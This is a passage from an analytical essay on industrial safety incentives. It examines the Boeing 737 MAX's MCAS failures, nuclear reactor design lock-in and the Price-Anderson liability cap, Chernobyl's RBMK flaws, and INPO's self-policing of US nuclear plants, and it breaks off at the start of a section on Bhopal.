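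Boeing employees noticed parts of the problem. In a simulator test in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance. He judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing gave the software more power to move the stabilizer at low speed, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

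Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. That August, the agency provisionally accepted that pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training, after a computer course it expected to take about two hours.

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia gave a false reading, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to switch off power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out how the crew had regained control. Another crew flew the same plane the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. As with the United crew's near miss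 in 1974, the pilots who most needed to know about this one had not heard of it.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346.

Indonesia's final accident report lists the design as one factor among several, along with a badly calibrated replacement sensor, the incomplete log and the way the crew handled the emergency. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS, but the NTSB thought they had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. Sensors sometimes break and pilots sometimes react slowly, so Boeing still needed a design that could withstand both.

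### Boeing's employees as the FAA's inspectors

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the manufacturer usually understands its own design better. So the agency authorizes some of the company's employees to check compliance on its behalf. This eases the regulator's lack of knowledge, but those employees still depend on the company for their salaries and careers.

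In 2016 Boeing surveyed these employees, and 39% of those who replied said they perceived undue pressure. At least four of them knew about the ten-second simulator test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One also took part in the 2013 decision to play down the fact that MCAS was a new system. The committee acknowledges that staying silent did not always break a rule. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed its certification of MCAS, and its draft report found no violation of FAA regulations.

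The FAA also let the plane keep flying between the crashes. In December 2018 it estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. Boeing was already working on new software, and the agency judged that it could wait for the fix. Investors were not alarmed either. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash to $440 nine days before the Ethiopian one.

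After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the United States followed on 13 March. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the two crashes at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest under the training promise. If avoiding that payment had been Boeing's only saving, taking the risk would have made financial sense only if the chance of such a disaster was below about 2%. The threatened loss was therefore large enough to influence the design, but only if decision-makers believed the risk was serious.

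Those people also had more immediate rewards. After the plane's first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer stock options for keeping to the schedule. It also gave its technical pilots an award for their work on the training that needed no simulator. The $19 billion loss came years later and fell on the company as a whole.

### The redesign and the criminal case

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator, which Boeing had recommended in January 2020. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, and gave the agency more control over the manufacturers'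 employees who act on its behalf.

The criminal case had less effect. In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge if the company kept to the terms of an agreement for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines and $243.6 million as a criminal fine. A jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, in 2022. In January 2024, just before the three years ended, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out its bolts. Prosecutors then decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. The government negotiated another settlement that required no guilty plea, and the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request in November 2025.

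By then Boeing had long since fixed MCAS. The grounding forced the change, because Boeing could not deliver planes until regulators were satisfied. Visibility also helped, since two new planes of the same model had crashed within five months and investigators soon found that the same software was involved in both. The Bonanza's weak tail killed more people than MCAS did, but it killed them a few at a time over decades, and Beech could keep blaming the pilots.

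The MAX weakens the claim that fear of a crash is enough to make manufacturers careful, though it does not refute aviation's success story. The airlines that bought the plane wanted to avoid simulator training, so customer pressure worked against safety on this point. Incident reporting could not make up for that before the first crash, because pilots had not heard of MCAS and had no reason to report a concern about it. The people who knew most about MCAS worked at Boeing, and the rules did not require the company to share its simulator test results.

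### Why aviation is slow to adopt AI

Will Hunt, a researcher at Georgetown University, explained in Fortune (2020) why aviation companies were adopting AI slowly, even though competition might be expected to push them into using it before it was safe. Aircraft certification requires engineers to analyse every possible input and output of a system. This often fails for AI models, because a slight change in the input can produce a very different output. Manufacturers and air traffic control firms also knew that new rules for AI were coming, and most didn't want to invest heavily in a product that those rules might exclude.

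Hunt gives the example of a project that would use AI to tell controllers at Heathrow when a plane has cleared the runway. Hunt thought the biggest obstacle was the lack of any safety rules for AI in aviation, which left the team to build the safety case from scratch. Hunt wanted regulators to have more money to develop such rules, and warned that this could otherwise take decades. The delay matters because some of these systems could make flying safer. But a company gains little by rushing out a system it can't get certified.

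MCAS was conventional software, not AI, but its history shows a weakness in this protection. Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of a 1967 plane, which let it avoid some of the requirements for a new one. The FAA allowed it to leave out a system that helps pilots sort through several alarms at once, common on new designs since 1982, after Boeing argued that adding it would be impractical and too expensive. Strict rules for new technology discourage companies from rushing it into service, but they also give companies an incentive to pass it off as a small change to an existing design.

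## Nuclear reactors: how the design was chosen and who bore the risk

Like Boeing, the US nuclear industry has built on an old design. Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States belongs to a family that the US Navy picked for submarines around 1950. Critics have long argued that safer reactors were possible and that the industry settled on this family too early. The choice put people living near the reactors at risk without giving them a say, and in 1957 Congress limited how much they could collect after an accident.

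### How a water-cooled reactor works

When a uranium atom splits, it releases heat and fast neutrons that can split more atoms. Slow neutrons do this much more readily than fast ones. In most power reactors, ordinary water flowing past the fuel slows the neutrons and carries away the heat. A pressurized-water reactor keeps this water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so it stays liquid at over 300°C. The hot water heats a second loop of water, which boils into steam that drives a turbine. A boiling-water reactor makes the steam in the reactor itself. Engineers call both types light-water reactors.

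Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, but the fuel still gives off heat because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep decaying. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat at full power gives off about 200 MW just after shutdown and about 15 MW a day later. Unless something removes this heat, it boils the water away and melts the fuel. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the reactors shut down when an earthquake struck, but a tsunami then flooded the backup generators that powered the cooling system, and three cores melted.

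Containment, the last barrier, is a strong steel or concrete structure around the reactor that traps steam and radioactive material if a pipe bursts or the fuel melts. When about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the containment kept in nearly all the dangerous material, whereas Fukushima's much smaller containments leaked.

Light-water reactors have one built-in advantage. If the water boils away, little is left to slow the neutrons, so the chain reaction dies down by itself, although the fuel still gives off decay heat.

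### From submarines to power stations

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, needed a compact power source quickly. Naval engineers already knew how to handle hot water and steam. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955 with a pressurized-water reactor. The second, the *Seawolf*, used liquid sodium as a coolant, which caused so much trouble that the Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one.

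The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used the type of reactor that Westinghouse was building for submarines, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. It produced 60 MW of electricity and cost $72.5 million, 50% more than planned. Bradley (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, reports that the station did not make electricity companies any more interested in nuclear power. By 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, had spent $586 million on it, while industry had spent $82 million. Bradley writes for a free-market institute that wants to end nuclear subsidies.

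Manufacturers then took on the risk of cost overruns. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515 MW boiling-water reactor in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million, less than the much smaller Shippingport plant had cost. Westinghouse matched the terms. The two companies may have lost as much as $1 billion on such contracts, and they stopped offering them in 1966, but by then buyers believed that nuclear power was cheap. Orders rose from seven reactors in 1965 to 27 in 1967. Electricity companies also risked little by building an expensive plant, because state regulators let them earn a return on whatever they had reasonably invested.

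Economists call it lock-in when an early design persists because later investment, skills and rules grew up around it. Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light-water reactors dominate the market largely because the Navy adopted them early and developed them heavily, even though many experts consider them inferior. The theory depends on increasing returns, which means that a technology gets better or cheaper as people use it more.

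An invented example shows how a worse design can win. Suppose the first light-water plant costs $100 million and the first plant of a rival type costs $90 million. For either type, the cost of the next plant falls by 10% each time the number built doubles. If the Navy has already paid for eight light-water reactors, the next costs about $73 million. A buyer will therefore choose light water, and that purchase will lower its cost further, even though the rival would have been cheaper after the same number of plants. No buyer has a reason to pay for the rival's early plants, since later buyers would get most of the benefit.

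### Were the other designs safer?

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had helped invent the pressurized-water reactor, came to doubt that it suited large power stations. The decay heat in a submarine's small core was manageable, but he worried that in a reactor many times larger, a cooling failure could let the fuel melt through its vessel and perhaps breach the containment too. Public safety would therefore depend on pumps and valves working.

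Oak Ridge was developing a reactor with its fuel dissolved in molten salt. The salt works at close to atmospheric pressure, so the reactor core has no high-pressure water to flash into steam. A plug of frozen salt sits in a drain below the core. If the power fails, the plug melts and the fuel runs into tanks shaped to let it cool without pumps. A small experimental version ran from 1965 to 1969. Weinberg later recalled Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman, suggesting that anyone so worried about reactor safety should leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his job soon afterwards, and the government ended the molten-salt programme.

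*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a post on the social science blog Understanding Society, says that light-water reactors blocked alternatives "that were both safer and more economical". No one has demonstrated this. The Oak Ridge experiment made less than 8 MW of heat and no electricity. Its fuel salt cracked the metal that held it, and pumping radioactive fuel around a plant makes every repair harder. Decades after the shutdown, workers found that uranium had moved from the stored salt into the pipework. Engineers might have solved these problems with more money, but a full-sized plant would probably have revealed others, as full-sized light-water plants did.

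Other alternatives had longer trials. Some of the fuel melted in a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit in 1966, and sodium burns in air. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years. Britain built a fleet of them, suffered long delays and high costs, and chose a pressurized-water design for its next station. Lock-in could explain even that decision, since the industry had far more experience with light water by then. But Britain's experience makes it hard to believe that a plainly better reactor was available in the 1960s. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, reviewed the leading alternatives in 2021 and found that most were not clearly safer than light water.

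Cowan's account of how light-water reactors came to dominate is convincing. It doesn't establish that another design would have been safer, because nobody developed the alternatives far enough to compare them.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In 1957 a government study estimated that a severe accident at a 200 MW plant thirty miles from a city could kill several thousand people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only a tiny fraction of that amount. Electricity companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would not build reactors without a limit on their liability, and in September Congress set one by passing the Price-Anderson Act.

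The system channels liability to the reactor's operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the owner must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public. Victims don't have to find out whether the operator, the designer or a valve maker caused the accident. Since 1966 the rule for severe releases has also been close to strict liability, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. According to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they need to show only their injury or loss, its amount and that the radioactive release caused it.

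Operators must also carry insurance, and large plants must buy as much as private insurers will sell. No insurer wanted to bear the risk of a nuclear disaster alone, so insurers formed pools in which each took a small share of every plant's risk. Only one pool, American Nuclear Insurers, still sells this insurance.

Under the original law, the government promised another $500 million if an accident used up the private insurance. The government charged $30 a year for each megawatt of a reactor's heat output. A reactor producing 1,000 MW of heat paid $30,000 a year, which would have been a fair price only if the chance of needing the full $500 million in a given year was about 1 in 17,000. The operator owed nothing beyond the insurance and the government's money.

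In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from the industry. If an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors split the excess equally, up to a limit for each reactor. The government's promise lapsed for large reactors in 1982, when there were enough of them to cover the original sum.

| | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
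| Private insurance | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| Next layer | $500 million from the government | Up to $165.9 million from each of 95 reactors, about $15.8 billion in all |
| Limit on liability | $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 prices) | About $16.3 billion |

Damage could well exceed the limit, and Congress would then decide whether to pay victims more. Arceneaux and colleagues collected operators' own worst-case estimates, which range from $6 billion to $57 billion, and they put the damage from Fukushima at over $200 billion.

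The arrangement makes money available to victims even if the plant's owner is nearly bankrupt, but it does less to encourage safer designs. The companies that design reactors owe the public nothing after an accident, so liability can influence their designs only if their customers insist on safer reactors. Sharing the cost weakens those customers' incentive to insist. If an accident did $5 billion of harm, insurance would pay the first $500 million, and every owner, including the one that caused the accident, would pay about $47 million per reactor towards the rest. But sharing the cost also gave owners a reason to watch one another, which became important in the industry's self-policing after Three Mile Island.

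An operator's strongest financial reason to avoid a meltdown is the loss of its own plant. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times the $71 million that insurers spent on the public's claims and legal costs.

### How big a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a hidden subsidy, because operators save the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Nobody sells such insurance, so its price must be estimated. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, fitted a curve to what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They used the curve to calculate the expected damage above the cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and at $22 million after 1988, when Congress raised the limit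 to about $7 billion.

But they had misread the insurance policy. They took it to cover only accidents whose total damage was under $160 million, when it pays the first $160 million of any accident, however large. If *D* is a reactor's accident damage in a year, in millions of dollars, the correct conditions are

average of min(*D*, 160) = 0.28

chance that *D* is above 10,000 = 0.0000008.

Under the first condition, the insurer expects to pay out $280,000 a year. Part of that goes towards the first slice of very large accidents, so it takes fewer accidents to explain the premium than Dubin and Rothwell thought. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) pointed out the mistake in a comment on the article. In *Capping Environmental Liability* they give corrected figures of $13.3 million before the change in the law and $2.3 million after it. For a reactor that makes 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the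 later figure is about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The corrected figure of $2.3 million is also shaky, because most of it must come from the assumed shape of the curve. A $100 billion accident with the probability given above would add only $80,000 a year to the expected damage. Anthony Heyes later warned in the magazine Regulation (2002) that both estimates were unreliable at best. The method assumes that somebody at the insurance company knows the true odds of a disaster, and Heyes thought that nobody did.

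Geoffrey Rothwell also came to a different view, concluding in a later article that the Act had given the industry no direct subsidy. The article is quoted in Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog. Without the Act, a company would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets, so victims might collect less than they do now. This is a good argument about compensation, but a company that would otherwise risk everything it owns still gains from a cap on its liability, which is presumably why the industry has lobbied so hard to keep it.

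The cap probably affected the number of reactors more than their design. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite a Canadian power company executive who said that a similar cap was a condition of building the company's station. The cap's effect on safety at existing plants is harder to see because regulators also set standards, though those standards leave operators some choice. In a court case over Canada's cap, an economist testifying for its opponents described a memo in which the operator Ontario Hydro looked for cheaper alternatives to spending more on safety.

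### The insurers' pool

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI businesses, argues that nuclear insurers have priced a rare catastrophe well. Engineers from the insurers' pool inspect each site and give it a rating that can raise its premium. These ratings tend to agree with the NRC's reports and the industry's own private safety index. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were allowing for serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The leading government study, from 1975, had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

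This is impressive, but the 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, when it was easier to be pessimistic. Insurers also charge more when they are unsure of a risk, so a high premium may reflect caution more than foresight. And they were pricing only their own share of the losses. An insurer that pays at most $500 million doesn't need to know whether the worst accident would cost $20 billion or $200 billion.

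The premiums can't have much influence. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average for a site in 2025 at about $1.5 million. A large reactor sells several hundred million dollars' worth of electricity a year, so even doubling the premium would barely affect its finances. Inspection and advice may do more. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout points out that the pool shares its inspection reports and recommendations with operators. The pool has no rivals, so it can inspect strictly without losing customers to them. The Hartford company did face that risk when it insured lap-joint boilers. But Hartford also wrote specifications for new boilers, whereas the evidence on the nuclear pool mostly concerns how well operators run plants that others have already designed.

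### The Soviet RBMK

Soviet reactor designers faced no lawsuits, insurers or private customers. Their RBMK reactor grew out of machines that made plutonium for bombs. Water cooled the fuel in about 1,700 separate tubes, and blocks of graphite slowed the neutrons. This design let workers replace fuel while the reactor ran and spared factories from having to forge a huge pressure vessel. But it had no Western-style containment around the whole reactor.

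Because graphite slowed the neutrons, the water affected the chain reaction mainly by absorbing them. If the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons and the reaction sped up, which made more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. In a light-water reactor, losing water slows the reaction.

The control rods had a flaw too. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod started down from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing part arrived. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power there for a few seconds.

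Soviet specialists knew about both problems. An accident at an RBMK near Leningrad damaged its fuel in 1975, and scientists who studied it recommended design changes, including a faster shutdown system. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the control-rod effect in 1983. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's atomic energy agency, wrote in 1992 that the chief designer then told other plants about the effect and said that the design would change. The group said the designer made no such change and the plants did not add the recommended precautions to their operating instructions.

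On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had let the reactor fall to very low power and withdrawn nearly all the control rods, breaking some operating rules. When they pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, most of them from radiation. A group of UN agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die of cancers caused by the accident.

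Secrecy helps explain why the flaws remained. Chernobyl's operators did not know the full story of the Leningrad accident, so they could not demand a fix or understand why they needed to keep more rods in the core. The ministry that developed the RBMK also built nuclear weapons, and its leading scientists had enormous prestige. Independent nuclear inspectors arrived only in the early 1980s and had little power. Refitting the reactors would also have meant shutting them down when the government wanted more electricity. Soviet officials at first blamed the operators for the disaster.

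After the accident, the Soviet Union quickly modified its other RBMKs. Engineers installed about 80 extra absorbers in each core and raised the fuel's enrichment slightly, which greatly reduced the void effect. They redesigned the control rods, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and added an emergency system that works in about 2.5 seconds. So a lack of engineering knowledge had not been the obstacle before 1986. The reactors still have no full containment, and several are running in Russia.

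Licensing probably did more than liability to keep American reactors safe. Reactor companies had to satisfy a licensing agency, in hearings where outsiders could read the safety case and attack it. Liability for nuclear accidents in the United States was capped and never fell on designers. The Soviet Union also built pressurized-water reactors, under the same secrecy and with the same absence of lawsuits as the RBMK, and they did not have the RBMK's runaway tendency, so liability alone does not explain why Western reactors were safe.

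### Have safety rules blocked safer reactors?

Regulators wrote most of the American rules with light-water reactors in mind, which may have deepened the lock-in. A company with a different design has to show which rules don't apply to it, persuade the NRC to accept alternatives, and pay for much of the time the agency spends on this. In December 2023, the NRC let Kairos Power build a small test reactor cooled by molten salt, the first reactor without water cooling to be approved for construction in the United States in more than 50 years.

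Even a small change to the familiar type could be expensive. NuScale designed a small light-water reactor that sits in a pool and can cool itself without electricity. The company says it spent over $500 million preparing its application, which it submitted at the end of 2016. The NRC certified the design in January 2023. That November, NuScale and its first customers cancelled their planned plant because the expected price of its power had risen too far.

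Bradley blames regulators for much of the industry's decline. The cost of new plants rose from under $1 million per megawatt in 1967 to between $3 million and $6 million by the mid-1970s, in 2010 prices, as rules multiplied and opponents sued. But in his account, companies had also scaled up too fast and built many one-off designs, interest rates rose, and growth in electricity demand halved. The first cancellation came in 1972, seven years before Three Mile Island.

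The rules did not stop safer light-water reactors either. In 2006 the NRC approved Westinghouse's AP1000, which can cool itself for three days without pumps or electricity, using water stored above the reactor. Building cost was a bigger obstacle for this design than getting approval. Two AP1000s opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, years late and billions of dollars over budget, and two in South Carolina were never finished.

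Licensing has since become much faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and reconsider its radiation limits. The same month, the agency approved a larger version of NuScale's reactor. In March 2026 it gave TerraPower, a company that Bill Gates founded, permission to build a sodium-cooled power reactor in Wyoming, about two years after the company applied. Another May 2025 order let the Department of Energy approve test reactors without an NRC licence. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors without telling the public, cutting hundreds of pages of requirements.

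Faster decisions could let a safer reactor compete at last, but they also leave less time to find a flaw in a design that nobody has run at full size. The liability system would do little to make up for that. The Congressional Research Service notes that reactors under 100 MW stay outside the shared payments and keep the 1957 limit of $560 million, which inflation has greatly eroded. Six of NuScale's 77 MW reactors at one site would need at most $74 million of private insurance in total, and the government would pay for damage above that, up to the limit. Bradley would repeal the Price-Anderson Act and remove the NRC from civilian nuclear power, leaving safety to owners and their insurers, though those insurers have never covered more than a small part of what a severe accident could cost.

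## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: when an industry polices itself

American nuclear companies have shared the cost of one another's worst accidents since Congress changed the Price-Anderson Act in 1975. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, only one company's reactor melted, but the public lost trust in all the nuclear companies. In response, they set up an institute that year to inspect each other's plants. After a far deadlier accident at Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Both schemes are self-regulation, but the nuclear one has a much better record.

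### From Three Mile Island to the institute

The accident at Three Mile Island began early on 28 March 1979, when pumps failed and the reactor shut itself down. A valve opened to relieve pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it did, so the operators did not realize that water was escaping. Other readings led them to believe, wrongly, that the system held too much water, so they cut the flow from the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted.

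Almost the same thing had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. But that reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had made both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not received a clear warning by the time of their accident, eighteen months after the one at Davis-Besse.

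A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. Two months later, in December 1979, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the fullest account of what followed. The title refers to how any one company could ruin the rest after the accident. Officials told Rees that each company had behaved like an "independent barony" until then. Rees considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

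### Grades behind closed doors

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An INPO inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from nuclear companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched crews handle emergencies in a simulator. They also examined maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with its mistakes. INPO paid industry salaries, which government agencies often can't afford, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

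INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, its president reads out every site's grade to the chief executives in a private room. About 40% of sites receive a 1, and 10% to 15% receive a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO recognizes only the plants with a 1.

INPO doesn't publish the grades, and it tells the NRC about specific plants only when it finds serious problems. Secrecy probably makes people franker with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are deserved. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

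The grades also affect insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the power companies own together, covers damage to their own plants. A separate pool covers claims by the public. NEIL's staff can visit INPO to see the grades, and NEIL charges less for highly rated plants. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight. When the commission reported in 2011, no company had ever left.

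### The sleeping operators of Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a letter recounting the institute's warnings. Philadelphia Electric's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors had found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they rated it 5 and called its standards "unacceptably low". In October 1986 they improved the rating to 4. Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to help the crews behave more professionally. The operators resented them. The engineers told managers what they saw on shift and, when nothing improved, they told the NRC.

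The NRC heard on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and it ordered the plant to shut down a week later (*Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). People the company interviewed described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

According to Pate's chronology, the plant ran for 15 months after INPO first gave it the lowest grade, while the NRC acted within a week of hearing about the sleeping operators. This does not support the National Commission's claim that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown.

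INPO had more influence over what happened next. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and sent the NRC a recovery plan. INPO told the board that senior management was the real problem and that any improvement under the plan was unlikely to last. In September 1987, INPO gave the plant another 5. In the January letter, Pate called the crews' behaviour an embarrassment to the nation. INPO also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

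TMIA, a local campaign group, dates Austin's resignation to 3 February, about three weeks after the letter. Trout, drawing on Rees, says INPO also brought about the chief executive's departure. INPO's private warnings had achieved little in three years, and it succeeded only after it took its concerns to the managers' superiors.

The regulator's power to close the plant also mattered far more than its fines. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* puts the shutdown's cost to Philadelphia Electric at about $250 million, mostly for replacement electricity and work on the plant. The NRC's fine, a record at the time, was $1.25 million.

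### Fewer shutdowns, and a hole in a reactor

An automatic emergency shutdown means something has gone wrong, so engineers use the number of shutdowns as a rough measure of safety. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, reports in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) that a typical plant went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. He also reports that plants' output rose from 63% to 92% of their maximum, and that workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

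INPO deserves only part of the credit for these improvements. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required better training and clearer control rooms and inspected plants more often, and operators gained experience. Every nuclear company joined INPO, so there are no non-member plants to compare. The companies' response to Peach Bottom is better evidence that INPO mattered, because INPO helped force out managers who had resisted both its advice and the regulator's.

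Shutdown counts can also miss a serious danger. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that tubes passing through the lid had cracked and leaked cooling water. Boric acid in the water had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was still holding back the high-pressure water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup cooling had failed, the core would probably have melted.

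Another plant had already found cracked tubes, so the NRC had asked plants of this type to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant but then let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the agency's risk estimate understated the danger and, even so, exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. NRC inspectors had seen rust and acid deposits but had not realized how serious they were. Because the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, it inspected the plant less often and asked fewer questions.

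INPO inspected every plant regularly, so its teams almost certainly visited while the hole was growing. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force blamed the NRC, the owner and the industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. INPO's founders had set it up largely to share that kind of experience.

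After the discovery of the damage, INPO sent its members a confidential report, which somebody leaked to the New York Times. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reports that INPO blamed the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same.

### Did competition make plants less safe?

At about the same time, starting in the late 1990s, many states exposed nuclear plants to more commercial pressure by opening the sale of electricity to competition. Until then, regulated companies had earned their return even if their reactors ran badly. Davis and Wolfram (2011) report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that 48 of the country's 103 reactors moved to independent companies selling at market prices.

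An independent owner might skip maintenance to save money. But a reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so the owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 2,000-megawatt plant sells $120,000 of electricity an hour, so an unplanned shutdown loses nearly $3 million in sales a day. Maintenance that prevents shutdowns can therefore improve both profit and safety.

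Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the sales as a natural experiment to test which effect was stronger, comparing how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and at those that stayed with regulated companies. The safety measures were fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. Relative to the others, the sold reactors became safer, even though they were producing more electricity.

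These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Davis and Wolfram found that emergency shutdowns fell after the sales, but the fall was not statistically significant. Their data ruled out an increase of more than about 5%.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller and weaker effect on malfunctions that lead to unplanned shutdowns, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The same volume of the journal includes a two-page *Comment* on their article. A result that depends on two years is too fragile to show that competition made reactors safer. The re-analysis also did not show the increase in danger that critics of the sales had feared.

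None of these measures reflects the chance of a catastrophe. Davis-Besse could have had an excellent record on all of them while acid was eating through its reactor lid. Hausman also warns that the result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, since owners otherwise have little reason to fear a shutdown. An owner about to close a plant permanently may also skip repairs because it expects little future profit from the plant.

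### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid. The water reacted with the liquid and heated it until a cloud of gas escaped over the city. The gas killed several thousand people within days and injured hundreds of thousands. The tank's refrigeration was off, and other equipment meant to cool, absorb or burn the gas was out of service or too small for such a leak.

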